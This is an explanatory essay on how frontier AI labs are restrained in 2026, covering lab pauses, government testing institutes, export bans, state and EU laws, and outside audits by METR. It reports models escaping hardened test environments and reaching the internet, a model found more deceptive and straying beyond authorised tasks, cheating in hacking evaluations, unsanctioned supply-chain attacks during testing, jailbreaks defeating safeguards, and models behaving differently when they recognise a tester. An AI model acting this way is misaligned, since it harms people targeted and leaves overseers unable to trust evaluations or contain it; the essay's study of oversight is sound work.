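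In a second, broader pause from 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The pause led to some real security work. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, frontier training now has no live internet connection, and a central system can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The company also had its strongest models attack the new barriers. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the models found ways out of hardened virtual machines (simulated computers that should seal a program in) and new routes to the internet.

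Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had also cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

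So a lab's own tests can stop a flagship model, which counts against the most cynical view of frameworks, that companies write them for show and ignore them when money is at stake. The delays were moderate, though. The longer halts lasted about two weeks each, and the next Astra model arrived about a month after the date planned for the cancelled one. OpenAI stopped only after its models had gone where they should not have, and it alone decided when it was safe to start again.

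### Why a promise made alone is fragile

Suppose that two labs find the same fault in their new models and that fixing it takes three months. If both pause to fix it, each gets an outcome worth 3. If both carry on, each gets 1, because they share the risk. If only one pauses, it loses customers and staff and gets 0, while the other takes the market and gets 4. Each lab does one point better by carrying on, whatever its rival does, so both carry on and get 1, though both would have preferred 3.

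The result changes if the fault also hurts the lab that ignores it. If any lab that carries on loses 2 points for lawsuits and wrecked servers, stopping becomes the better choice whatever the rival does. OpenAI's pauses fit this version, because a model that breaks out of its test environment endangers the company's own systems and exposes the company to prosecution. A promise made by one lab alone is weakest for risks that hurt the lab much less, such as a model that slightly raises the chance of an epidemic somewhere.

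Anthropic gave a related reason for dropping its promise to pause. If one developer stops while the rest go on with weak protections, the least careful companies set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research at the frontier. Society could then be worse off than if nobody had paused. But every lab can use this argument, and each judges for itself how careless its rivals are. Anthropic also conceded that the situation had not yet arisen. Giving up the promise in advance was at least more honest than keeping one it expected to break.

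Both companies try to make their restraint depend on what others do. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without them, but it must announce the change, remain more protective than the rival, and not meaningfully increase the overall risk. These conditions prevent a sudden collapse in standards but would not prevent a gradual one, since a lab could keep weakening its safeguards as a careless competitor does, as long as it remained slightly more protective.

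Anthropic has committed to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, or strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk and its own protections are worse. Anthropic admits that it often won't know whether these conditions hold, so the commitments may never take effect. They would be good promises if labs could see into each other's safety work.

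*Who Can Say No?* by Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) recounts how, in September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic publicly called for a slower pace, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind broadly agreed. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that each company can slow only itself, and that companies are also under financial pressure not to slow down. One estimate put Anthropic's agreements to buy computing power at up to $517 billion over eleven months, and a company with bills that large can't easily pause.

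OpenAI concluded that the same mandatory rules should apply to all labs. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), the company's head of global affairs, wrote that frontier labs "largely set their own rules" and asked Congress for mandatory requirements. A company can call for a law knowing that Congress is unlikely to pass one, but it would still be odd to trust self-regulation more than the labs do.

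### Who inside a lab can stop it?

A lab's own people might restrain it when rivals and regulators can't, and among them the board has the most formal power. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has the authority to delay a release until the company has dealt with a safety concern, and the board can dismiss the chief executive.

OpenAI's board used that last power in November 2023, when it removed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered them jobs. Within five days Altman was back and most of the directors who had voted to remove him were leaving the board. The dispute was not over a particular model, so it offers little evidence of how a board would handle a bad test result. But directors at any lab now know that dismissing a popular chief executive could drive away the company's staff.

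Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust to protect its board from commercial pressure. The trustees have no financial stake in the company and elect a majority of its directors. They have less influence over individual models. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the company's scaling policy, normally approve a risk report first and inform the board and the trust afterwards. The one exception is when Anthropic justifies going ahead largely on the grounds that other companies' models already pose the same danger. In that case, both the board and the trust must approve the report. The Responsible Scaling Officer also interprets the policy, and so would probably have a large say in whether the exception applies.

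In April 2026 the trust gained the power to demand an outside review of a risk report and to approve the reviewers. That power may prove more useful than the veto, because trustees who meet occasionally would struggle to find a flaw in a technical argument written by the company's own scientists. The trustees can also replace directors, but a model might be on sale long before a new board could act. When Anthropic set up the trust, it allowed a large enough majority of shareholders to change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

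Employees see problems first, and at Anthropic they can report a suspected breach of the policy anonymously. The company promises to investigate, to protect them from retaliation and to update the board every quarter. It shares unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, and its contracts must not stop people from raising safety concerns in public. OpenAI lets employees report concerns and ask for a summary of a model's test results. These channels get information to people with power, but neither lab's framework gives an engineer who thinks a training run is dangerous the right to halt it. Rosenbacke and colleagues contrast this with a Toyota factory, where any worker can pull a cord to stop the production line and nobody may punish them for it.

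How a lab organises its safety staff also affects what they notice. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this, according to an update to Constantin's article *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026). The newspaper and OpenAI agree that separate leaders now handle biological and cyber risks. OpenAI said that these leaders all report to Jain, so the disagreement is partly about what counts as a team. The arrangement may work well for risks that fall within one specialty, but some risks span several, such as a model using hacking skills to escape its monitors.

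Staff who lose an internal argument can resign and speak out. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused the labs of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on testing whether its alignment methods work, stayed. He put the risk that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Amodei called for a slower pace days after Coxon resigned, though the two events may be largely unrelated.

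A resignation can inform the public and embarrass a company, but it can't stop a training run, and it removes a worried employee from the company, where their concern is most useful. Staff have more power when they act together. In 2023, OpenAI employees overturned a board decision within days by threatening to leave. A similar threat could probably stop the release of a dangerous model, but so far employees have used this power only to bring back a chief executive.

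## What can governments do when labs take part by choice?

A lab's staff can see a danger and still be overruled. Governments have therefore set up their own teams of specialists, who try to make models fail before customers get them. In Britain and the United States, these teams usually test only what the labs agree to show them.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the government renamed it in 2025. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that AISI's work covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons and the manipulation of human behaviour, and that other countries treat the institute as a template. Australia opened its own centre a year after one of AISI's leaders visited.

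The American institute, CAISI, is a small office in the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department. It too began as a "safety" institute, under President Biden. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* notes that both bodies have gradually moved from safety towards security, and that CAISI's mandate now centres on national security. Harms such as a chatbot giving teenagers dangerous advice presumably fall outside that mandate.

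### How a voluntary test works

Governments can get access to labs' models through voluntary agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with CAISI's predecessor in 2024, and NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. CAISI can test these companies' models before and after public release. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

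Labs frequently give CAISI a version with the safeguards reduced or removed, because testers can't measure how much a model knows about nerve agents if it refuses every question about them. The testers also need the finished product to find out whether the safeguards hold. Some of the work can take place in classified settings, where weapons experts can use real secrets that they couldn't type into a company's website.

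CAISI's announcement gives no minimum period for a test. Anthropic said that outside testing of one model in 2026 took place in the weeks before launch, so testers may have little time to repeat an experiment that gives an odd result.

The lab usually hears the findings first, so that it can fix what the testers found. In the United States, experts from other agencies can take part in the tests and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. The public hears last, if at all. Some findings appear in the system card, the document a lab publishes about a new model, and AISI also publishes its own reports. CAISI used to do the same, but Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that in June 2026 the administration stopped it from publishing model assessments.

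If an institute objects to a release, the lab can go ahead anyway. The institute can try to persuade the lab or warn ministers, but according to Transformer, nobody in the federal government or at the labs has a legal duty to listen to CAISI. AISI has no regulatory powers either, though it is better connected, as its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI.

AISI also has more than three times CAISI's staff and almost six times its funding, which is about $15 million this year. Transformer found that the system cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 listed several vulnerabilities that AISI discovered and none that CAISI did. The comparison could be unfair to CAISI because some of its findings may be classified, but such a large difference in funding probably affects their work.

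### What a joint test found

In autumn 2024, the two institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. They examined its abilities in biology, hacking and software development, and then its safeguards. Each institute ran its own tests and compared the results with those of earlier models.

The American team gave the model 40 publicly available hacking challenges. It solved 32.5% of them, while the best comparison model solved 35%, so by this measure the upgrade was not a major advance. Both teams also tested the safeguards with jailbreaks that anyone could find online, and these routinely got the model to answer questions it should have refused.

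Anthropic released the model on 22 October, four weeks before the date AISI gives for the joint report, 19 November. Early customers therefore had no way of knowing that two governments had bypassed the safeguards using techniques developed by others. The weakness mattered less then than it would now, because the model couldn't help an attacker very much. But the institutes had compared the model with its rivals without setting a standard it had to meet, so it could not pass or fail.

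More recent tests look at what models do when they work alone for long periods. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all its evaluations of hacking ability. In September it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people rely on) in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

Such tests can be dangerous. During a routine evaluation in 2026, AI agents at AISI took what the institute called "sustained, unsanctioned action" against real people and organisations. AISI itself disclosed the incident and later published an analysis of why Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack that nobody had asked for. It has since tightened the security of its tests but acknowledges that work remains. An institute that runs dangerous models with their safeguards off needs containment as good as a lab's, but it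 has a far smaller budget.

### The order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order meant to make early access more regular. He had postponed a signing ceremony in May over concerns that the order could harm American competitiveness. In the meantime, the proposed review window shrank from 90 days to 30, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

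The order gave agencies 60 days to design the following process:

1. The government builds a classified benchmark of hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer may ask whether a model it is working on qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
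4. The developer and the government choose the partners together, with the aim of strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure such as banks and power companies.

Many news reports described the order's voluntary review window as 30 days before public release. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) points out that the order's text refers to trusted partners, who often get a model shortly before everyone else. The 30 days are also a maximum, so a lab that offered three days would still meet the order's terms.

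The order does not let the government demand a model, require changes to it or delay its launch until tests are finished. It also states that nothing in this part authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. Some officials had earlier talked of an "FDA for AI", after the agency that must approve new drugs before they are sold. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* notes that the May draft had already ruled this out. The review covers only hacking, so a model that was excellent at designing biological viruses but poor at breaking into computers would not qualify.

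Labs still have commercial reasons to take part. Tech Times suggests that banks, hospitals and defence contractors may trust a supplier more if it cooperates with federal testers.

The public has had little chance to judge the process. On 3 August a White House official said the tests were final but did not immediately say which metrics the government would use or how it would report the results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Some secrecy is sensible, since a published hacking test would soon end up in training data. But the government could say which labs took part, and for how many days, without helping attackers.

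### When the government stopped asking

Ten days after the order, the same administration forced a model offline.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to trusted partners for cyber defence. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) reports that the US government, AISI, private organisations and the company's own teams had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities at once.

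On the afternoon of Friday 12 June, the company received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including those who worked at Anthropic, from both models. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone.

The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in reaching that conclusion, but it still trained a new filter. It says the filter blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks harmless requests more often. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both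 were extraordinarily strong.

On 26 June the government let more than 100 American companies and institutions use Mythos 5, according to Reuters' *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026), and on 30 June it lifted the controls. The Jerusalem Post's *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department* quotes a letter in which the Commerce Secretary said Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on releases of these and future models and to report malicious activity.

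OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and limited access to a small group of vetted partners. Altman did not mind the testing, but he wrote, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers."

The June order and the June ban are legally compatible. The clause against licensing only prevents anyone from reading a licensing power into that part of the order, and it did not change the government's existing export powers. So the federal government could take a frontier model off the market without going to court, at least when it could treat foreigners' access as an export. OpenAI was legally free to refuse the request about GPT-5.6, but it had just seen a competitor lose its best models overnight.

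This threat makes labs more cooperative, but it is a poor substitute for regulation. The letter to Anthropic gave no details of the security concern, and the company had no published standard to meet in advance. Anthropic argued that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent statutory process based on technical facts. This argument seems right, even though it serves Anthropic's interests.

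The government's own experts had little say. Transformer reports that CAISI appears to have tested the model days before it went offline, and that CAISI's director, Chris Fall, received a briefing. But it also reports that the outcome depended on a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

### Which government tests first?

In the autumn, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) learned that its access to models depended on Washington as well as on the labs. Kelly (2026) reported on 9 September, in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, that Anthropic had left AISI out of the pre-release tests of Mythos 5.1, the first time this had happened with an Anthropic model. Later that month, Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the White House wanted an American review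 of new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the British one, "because they're American companies".

On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the administration had withdrawn its request that developers not share new models with AISI before release, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

The dispute was short, but for some weeks Britain's institute, the better funded of the two, risked losing early access to the most capable American models. Britain had no law it could use to require that access. The two governments' agreement to share research and testing didn't prevent the request.

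### Three rules that became harder

A government can go further than a request, without imposing an emergency ban, by attaching legal consequences to a document that began as voluntary. The European Union, California and New York have each done this differently.

**The EU Code of Practice.** Since 2 August 2025, the AI Act has placed duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Providers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

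The act states these duties broadly. The Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, turns them into detailed steps. A company that signs must write a safety framework, send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model, and report serious incidents within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm.

Signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that doesn't sign must still meet its duties under the AI Act and find another way to show that it does. It can also expect more questions from the Commission. A lab therefore gains much less by withdrawing from the code than it would by leaving the White House accord.

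Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself, or appoint independent experts to evaluate it. It can require a company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The powers are four months old, so it is too early to judge how firmly the Commission will use them.

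**California's SB 53** turned safety frameworks into legal duties. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must follow their frameworks and publish a report with each new frontier model, and they must not make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, developers must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. It does not let officials test a model, and it sets no minimum level of safety.

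Attorney General Bonta's lawsuit against OpenAI shows that California is willing to take a frontier lab to court over how it develops and tests models. The court's decision will matter more than any fine, because fines are capped at $1 million per violation, which a company of OpenAI's size could easily pay.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, but it takes effect on 1 January 2027, so nobody has enforced it yet. It covers much the same companies as SB 53 and, like that law, requires them to publish and follow a framework. They have only 72 hours to report a safety incident. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers.

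The bill the legislature passed was much tougher. It would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeated violations. The ban was dropped in negotiations with the governor, and the final version was close to California's law.

| | EU AI Act and Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of model | More than 10²⁵ operations for the strictest duties | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations |
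| In force | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 2 to 15 days under the Code | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Can officials test a model without the lab's consent? | Yes | No | No |

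The last row shows how Europe differs from the two states. California and New York can only hold a lab to the rules the lab set for itself, whereas the European Commission can examine the model and disagree with the lab about the risk.

### Does needing the lab's goodwill make a tester timid?

Supporters of voluntary testing can point to its speed. By February 2024, three months after it opened, AISI had begun testing models before their release. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and waited more than five years for its powers over general-purpose models.

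When labs cooperate, governments also get help that is difficult to compel. A law can force a company to hand over a model, but the company's engineers can still be slow to explain how the safeguards fit together or where they would attack them. In June, Anthropic promised to have its own staff work alongside government testers and to provide a significant amount of computing power.

The same promise worries critics, because an institute that uses a lab's computers and engineers may hesitate to embarrass the lab. Without ever refusing access, the lab could be less generous next time, offering one week instead of three. Outsiders would find this hesitation very hard to detect, since they can't see a criticism that the testers chose not to publish.

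AISI has so far been more willing to publish unwelcome findings than this objection would predict. It published its finding about GPT-6 Astra while OpenAI was already under intense criticism. In February 2026 it described an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, and Microsoft still signed up for a new partnership in May. Labs apparently value skilled free testing, and being seen to cooperate, enough to accept some bad publicity. It is less clear that AISI would publicly tell a lab to hold back a model, which would hurt the company far more than an embarrassing finding.

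CAISI's troubles have come mainly from the White House. Transformer reports that in April the White House removed the institute's new head, Collin Burns, after four days. Observers attributed this partly to the White House's hostility towards Anthropic, his former employer. The ban on publishing followed in June. If CAISI is now cautious, it probably has more to fear from its own government than from the labs. Bills in Congress would write its job into law, giving it some protection from both.

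Another weakness of relying on goodwill, which even brave testers can't fix, is that the labs with the most to hide have the most reason to stay away. Suppose that taking part is worth 10 units to a lab, in reputation and in faults found early, and that a damaging finding would set it back by 100 units. A lab that puts the chance of such a finding at 5% expects to lose 5 and takes part, while a lab that puts it at 30% expects to lose 30 and declines. The institute then tests only the safer model.

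If declining also lowered the second lab's payoff by 25, because an official might ban its model or a regulator might intervene anyway, the lab would do better to take part. The June ban may have had this effect, but labs can't plan around a threat that comes without warning. A standing legal right to test would have the same effect more predictably, and officials would rarely have to use it. Of the three governments, only the EU has such a right, and it will need testers as capable as AISI's to make the threat credible.

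## What can an outside auditor establish?

An outside auditor, like most government testers, needs the lab's invitation, but once invited can examine the company as well as its model.

### Testing a model, auditing a company

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 before its release. METR staff accessed the model through an API (the connection that outside software uses) and gave it 38 of their hardest software tasks. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that every public model METR had tried had failed, and it did so well overall that METR couldn't measure the limit of its ability with these tasks. Using a little extra information from Anthropic, METR still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

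METR's results on software tasks give readers some information about Mythos 5 but almost none about Anthropic. METR couldn't learn from those tasks how long employees had already been using the model, who could have copied its weights, or whether anyone had the authority to stop the launch. To find out, an auditor would have to check the company's records and ask its staff.

Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for a wrong conclusion about a whole company that someone draws from one part of it. They describe four ways to make this mistake:

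- A lab runs many models at once, including research versions with wider permissions than the public product. The model that the auditor sees may be the best behaved of them.
- Settings change after the test. If the lab relaxes a filter or connects the model to a new tool, the old result may no longer apply, even though the weights are the same.
- Safe parts can make an unsafe whole. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may still do harm inside a program that chains many small steps together.
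- The lab may guard its public product well and its weights badly. Whoever steals the weights can run the model without the product's filters.

The models that attacked Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 were unreleased, so even a perfect audit of the products OpenAI was selling would have missed them. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine a company's models and also how it makes decisions and uses its computing hardware.

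### Four levels of assurance

Audits also differ in how much the auditor has to rely on the company's word. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4. At each higher level, the auditor sees more, stays longer and trusts the company less.

| Level | Time | Access | What the auditor can catch | What can still fool the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Usually a few weeks | Several versions of the model through an API, with filters on or off; some internal documents; a few key staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and paperwork | Any intentional concealment |
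| 2, moderate | Months | A partial view of the model's workings; samples of logs; records of decisions and computing use; interviews across departments | Negligence; cherry-picked test results; rules that staff don't follow in practice | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Years, without a break | Every model, including its weights; any system, process or decision; all relevant staff | Most concealment and corner-cutting; undisclosed major training runs | Compromised monitoring equipment; collusion among several parties |
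| 4, very high | Continuous | Full access for several independent teams; records that reveal tampering; inspections at short notice | Deliberate deception, including hidden training runs | Entirely new tricks; doctored chips; unknown flaws in the cryptography |

A level 1 auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. A level 2 auditor could say that it had repeated the company's tests and confirmed that staff followed the release rules for this model. A level 3 auditor could vouch that the company had declared every large training run. Level 4 is based partly on arms control, where inspectors assume the other side may cheat. Brundage and colleagues think the United States and China might need it to check each other's compliance with an AI agreement.

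They recommend level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general because evaluators can already do it. No one had managed a higher level when they wrote in January 2026, and even a brief outside review is better evidence than a company's report on itself. They concede that some other industries would not call level 1 an audit.

Their near-term goal is level 2 for the most advanced developers, which they define roughly as companies that have built a model within three months of the state of the art during the past year. Mistakes at these companies could do the most harm, and a level 2 auditor relies on direct evidence instead of the company's statements. They thought evaluators could reach level 2 by mid-2026 if someone invested in common methods and in ways to protect trade secrets. They called level 3 very difficult at present and level 4 infeasible.

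Cost is a weaker reason to stop at level 2. Brundage and colleagues guess, with great uncertainty, that a level 1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, that level 2 starts at around $1 million, and that the higher levels would cost several million dollars a year. A company that spends billions on computing power could easily afford any of these. But several co-authors work for groups that test or audit AI, including METR and Apollo Research, which would benefit if labs bought more audits.

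A lab that hired an evaluator for three weeks of level 1 work could plausibly claim to have kept its promise under the White House accord.

### One claim at each level

Suppose a lab says it tested a model for biological risk before staff used it. It says the tests ended on 10 March and employees got access on 12 March. In fact, 40 engineers had been using the model to write code since 1 March.

A level 1 auditor reads the test report, which carries the right date, and interviews the head of safety, who believes the official account. The auditor also runs its own biology questions and gets similar scores. It can confirm that the model's abilities are about what the lab reported and that the paperwork is consistent with the claim. But it has only the lab's account of the order of events, so it does not catch the engineers.

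At level 2, the auditor repeats some of the lab's tests and checks that staff are using the same version that the lab tested. It also samples the March access logs and talks to engineers as well as managers. One engineer mentions that she had the model "from the start of the month", which shows that the claim is false. But the auditor would miss the early use if the 40 engineers had worked on a separate cluster outside the sample and none of them was interviewed.

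A level 3 auditor monitors the models a lab uses internally, so in March the computing records would have shown it that chips were running an undeclared model. To hide this, the lab would have had to corrupt the monitoring. Level 4 guards against that too, with logs that reveal tampering, checks built into the chips, and teams of auditors who work independently of one another.

A lab's claim may be true but mean very little. For example, a lab that asked its model ten multiple-choice questions about viruses could truthfully say it had tested the model for biological risk. An auditor at any of the four levels could call the test weak, but the lab could reply that its safety framework didn't require a better one. Vague words in the frameworks, such as "significant", therefore weaken audits too.

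### Seven weeks with Anthropic's evidence

METR did a review of this kind between 6 March and 27 April 2026. In its February risk report, Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Most of the company's autonomy tests had become too easy for the model, so the argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level Anthropic researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

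METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) lists what the reviewers could see. Anthropic gave them the survey questions, details of how it had followed up the answers, an internal review of the report and some results from its monitoring for signs that research was speeding up. They could ask Anthropic staff questions in a shared Slack channel. They also had five passages, obtained during an earlier review, that Anthropic had cut from the public version.

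The survey was weak evidence. Its lowest answer, "unlikely", covered any chance below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 1% had to give the same answer as one who put it at 49%. Five of the 16 participants initially chose a higher answer. Anthropic wrote to those five to clarify what they meant, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR (2026) wrote in the summary of its original review that Anthropic had counted this missing response as a negative one.

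METR also found a gap in Anthropic's reasoning. Anthropic had tried to rule out full automation of AI research, but AI could speed up research dangerously even if people still chose its direction.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of science. But it didn't think Anthropic's evidence established that conclusion.

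It would be hard for a reader of the public report to discover the missing answer, because the survey's raw results were private.

Anthropic was expected to correct the statement after seeing METR's draft, and METR published versions of its review with and without that correction. The error was small and did not change the verdict, but only someone with access to the company's correspondence could have caught it.

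In its review, METR saw only summaries of Anthropic's conversations with the five employees. It also lacked the expertise to investigate in depth whether AI research gives early warning of automation in fields such as biology. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it did not, and it redacted nothing. A veto would have been hard to hide, because METR was free to tell people that the review was under way.

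### Deeper access, less to show for it

METR returned for a closer look between 12 August and 29 October, when it had the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time staff inside Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. The review came close to level 2 in access and length, but METR was studying how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating, not its safety practices as a whole.

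METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. The estimate is rough, and METR would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times that rate.

With this access, METR could compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how they differed. The public risk report of August put the speed-up from AI at "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and added that the overall speed-up might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording was not false, but it sounded more reassuring than the private wording.

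METR also publicly disagreed with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Readers can't check most of the reasoning, though. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it removed confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could share its main conclusions and had the right to say that evidence had been redacted, so it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

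METR saw far more in the autumn than in the spring, but it could make only part of that evidence public, whereas Anthropic had cut nothing from METR's spring review. Some of this trade-off between access and disclosure is unavoidable, because the most informative evidence about a lab is often what its rivals would most like to have. Outsiders now have to trust METR's judgement where they previously had to trust Anthropic's, which is progress as long as METR is competent and independent.

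### People as well as documents

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks auditors mainly need access to people. He told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none.

He exaggerates, since METR learned a good deal from a few documents. But it learned about the missing survey answer through correspondence, when it could ask what a sentence in the report was based on. In an earlier METR review, follow-up questions helped Anthropic notice that its own staff had misunderstood one another about whether its training methods might make a model's reasoning harder to monitor. No document could have recorded that misunderstanding, because nobody at the company knew about it.

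Labs have begun to offer this sort of contact. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started to receive "employee-like access". OpenAI's Sam Altman promised similar access, and on 16 November his company signed agreements with four outside assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of what Altman had promised. Until labs and auditors agree on what "employee-level" access includes, outsiders can't tell from the phrase whether an auditor can question engineers directly.

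### Models that recognise the tester

In August 2026, researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, and their collaborators reported that a model may not behave quite the same way for other people as it does for an auditor testing it, although auditors usually assume that it would.

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, shows the model a logged-in user's email address. In *User awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues used this to present Claude with 280 user identities in four equal groups: famous people in AI, many of them safety researchers; unknown people with the same employers; celebrities from outside AI; and ordinary Americans. Claude did four tasks unrelated to the user's identity. It predicted its own behaviour in ethical dilemmas, estimated its chance of solving hard problems, graded answers and responded to borderline requests. Each task had 100 items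 per identity.

The average effects were small. With famous AI people, Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said, and 1.5 points less confident of solving a hard problem, than with ordinary users. Its grades were also lower by 0.11 points out of 10. Unknown people with the same employers produced smaller shifts in the same direction.

Some individuals had a much larger effect. When the user was identified as Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, the model's confidence in its own behaviour fell by 5 points, and it treated her borderline requests as suspicious 7.3 points less often. Zhong and colleagues then tested the effect of her identity on 24 models from six families. Confidence fell in 22 of them, and the drop was statistically significant in 16.

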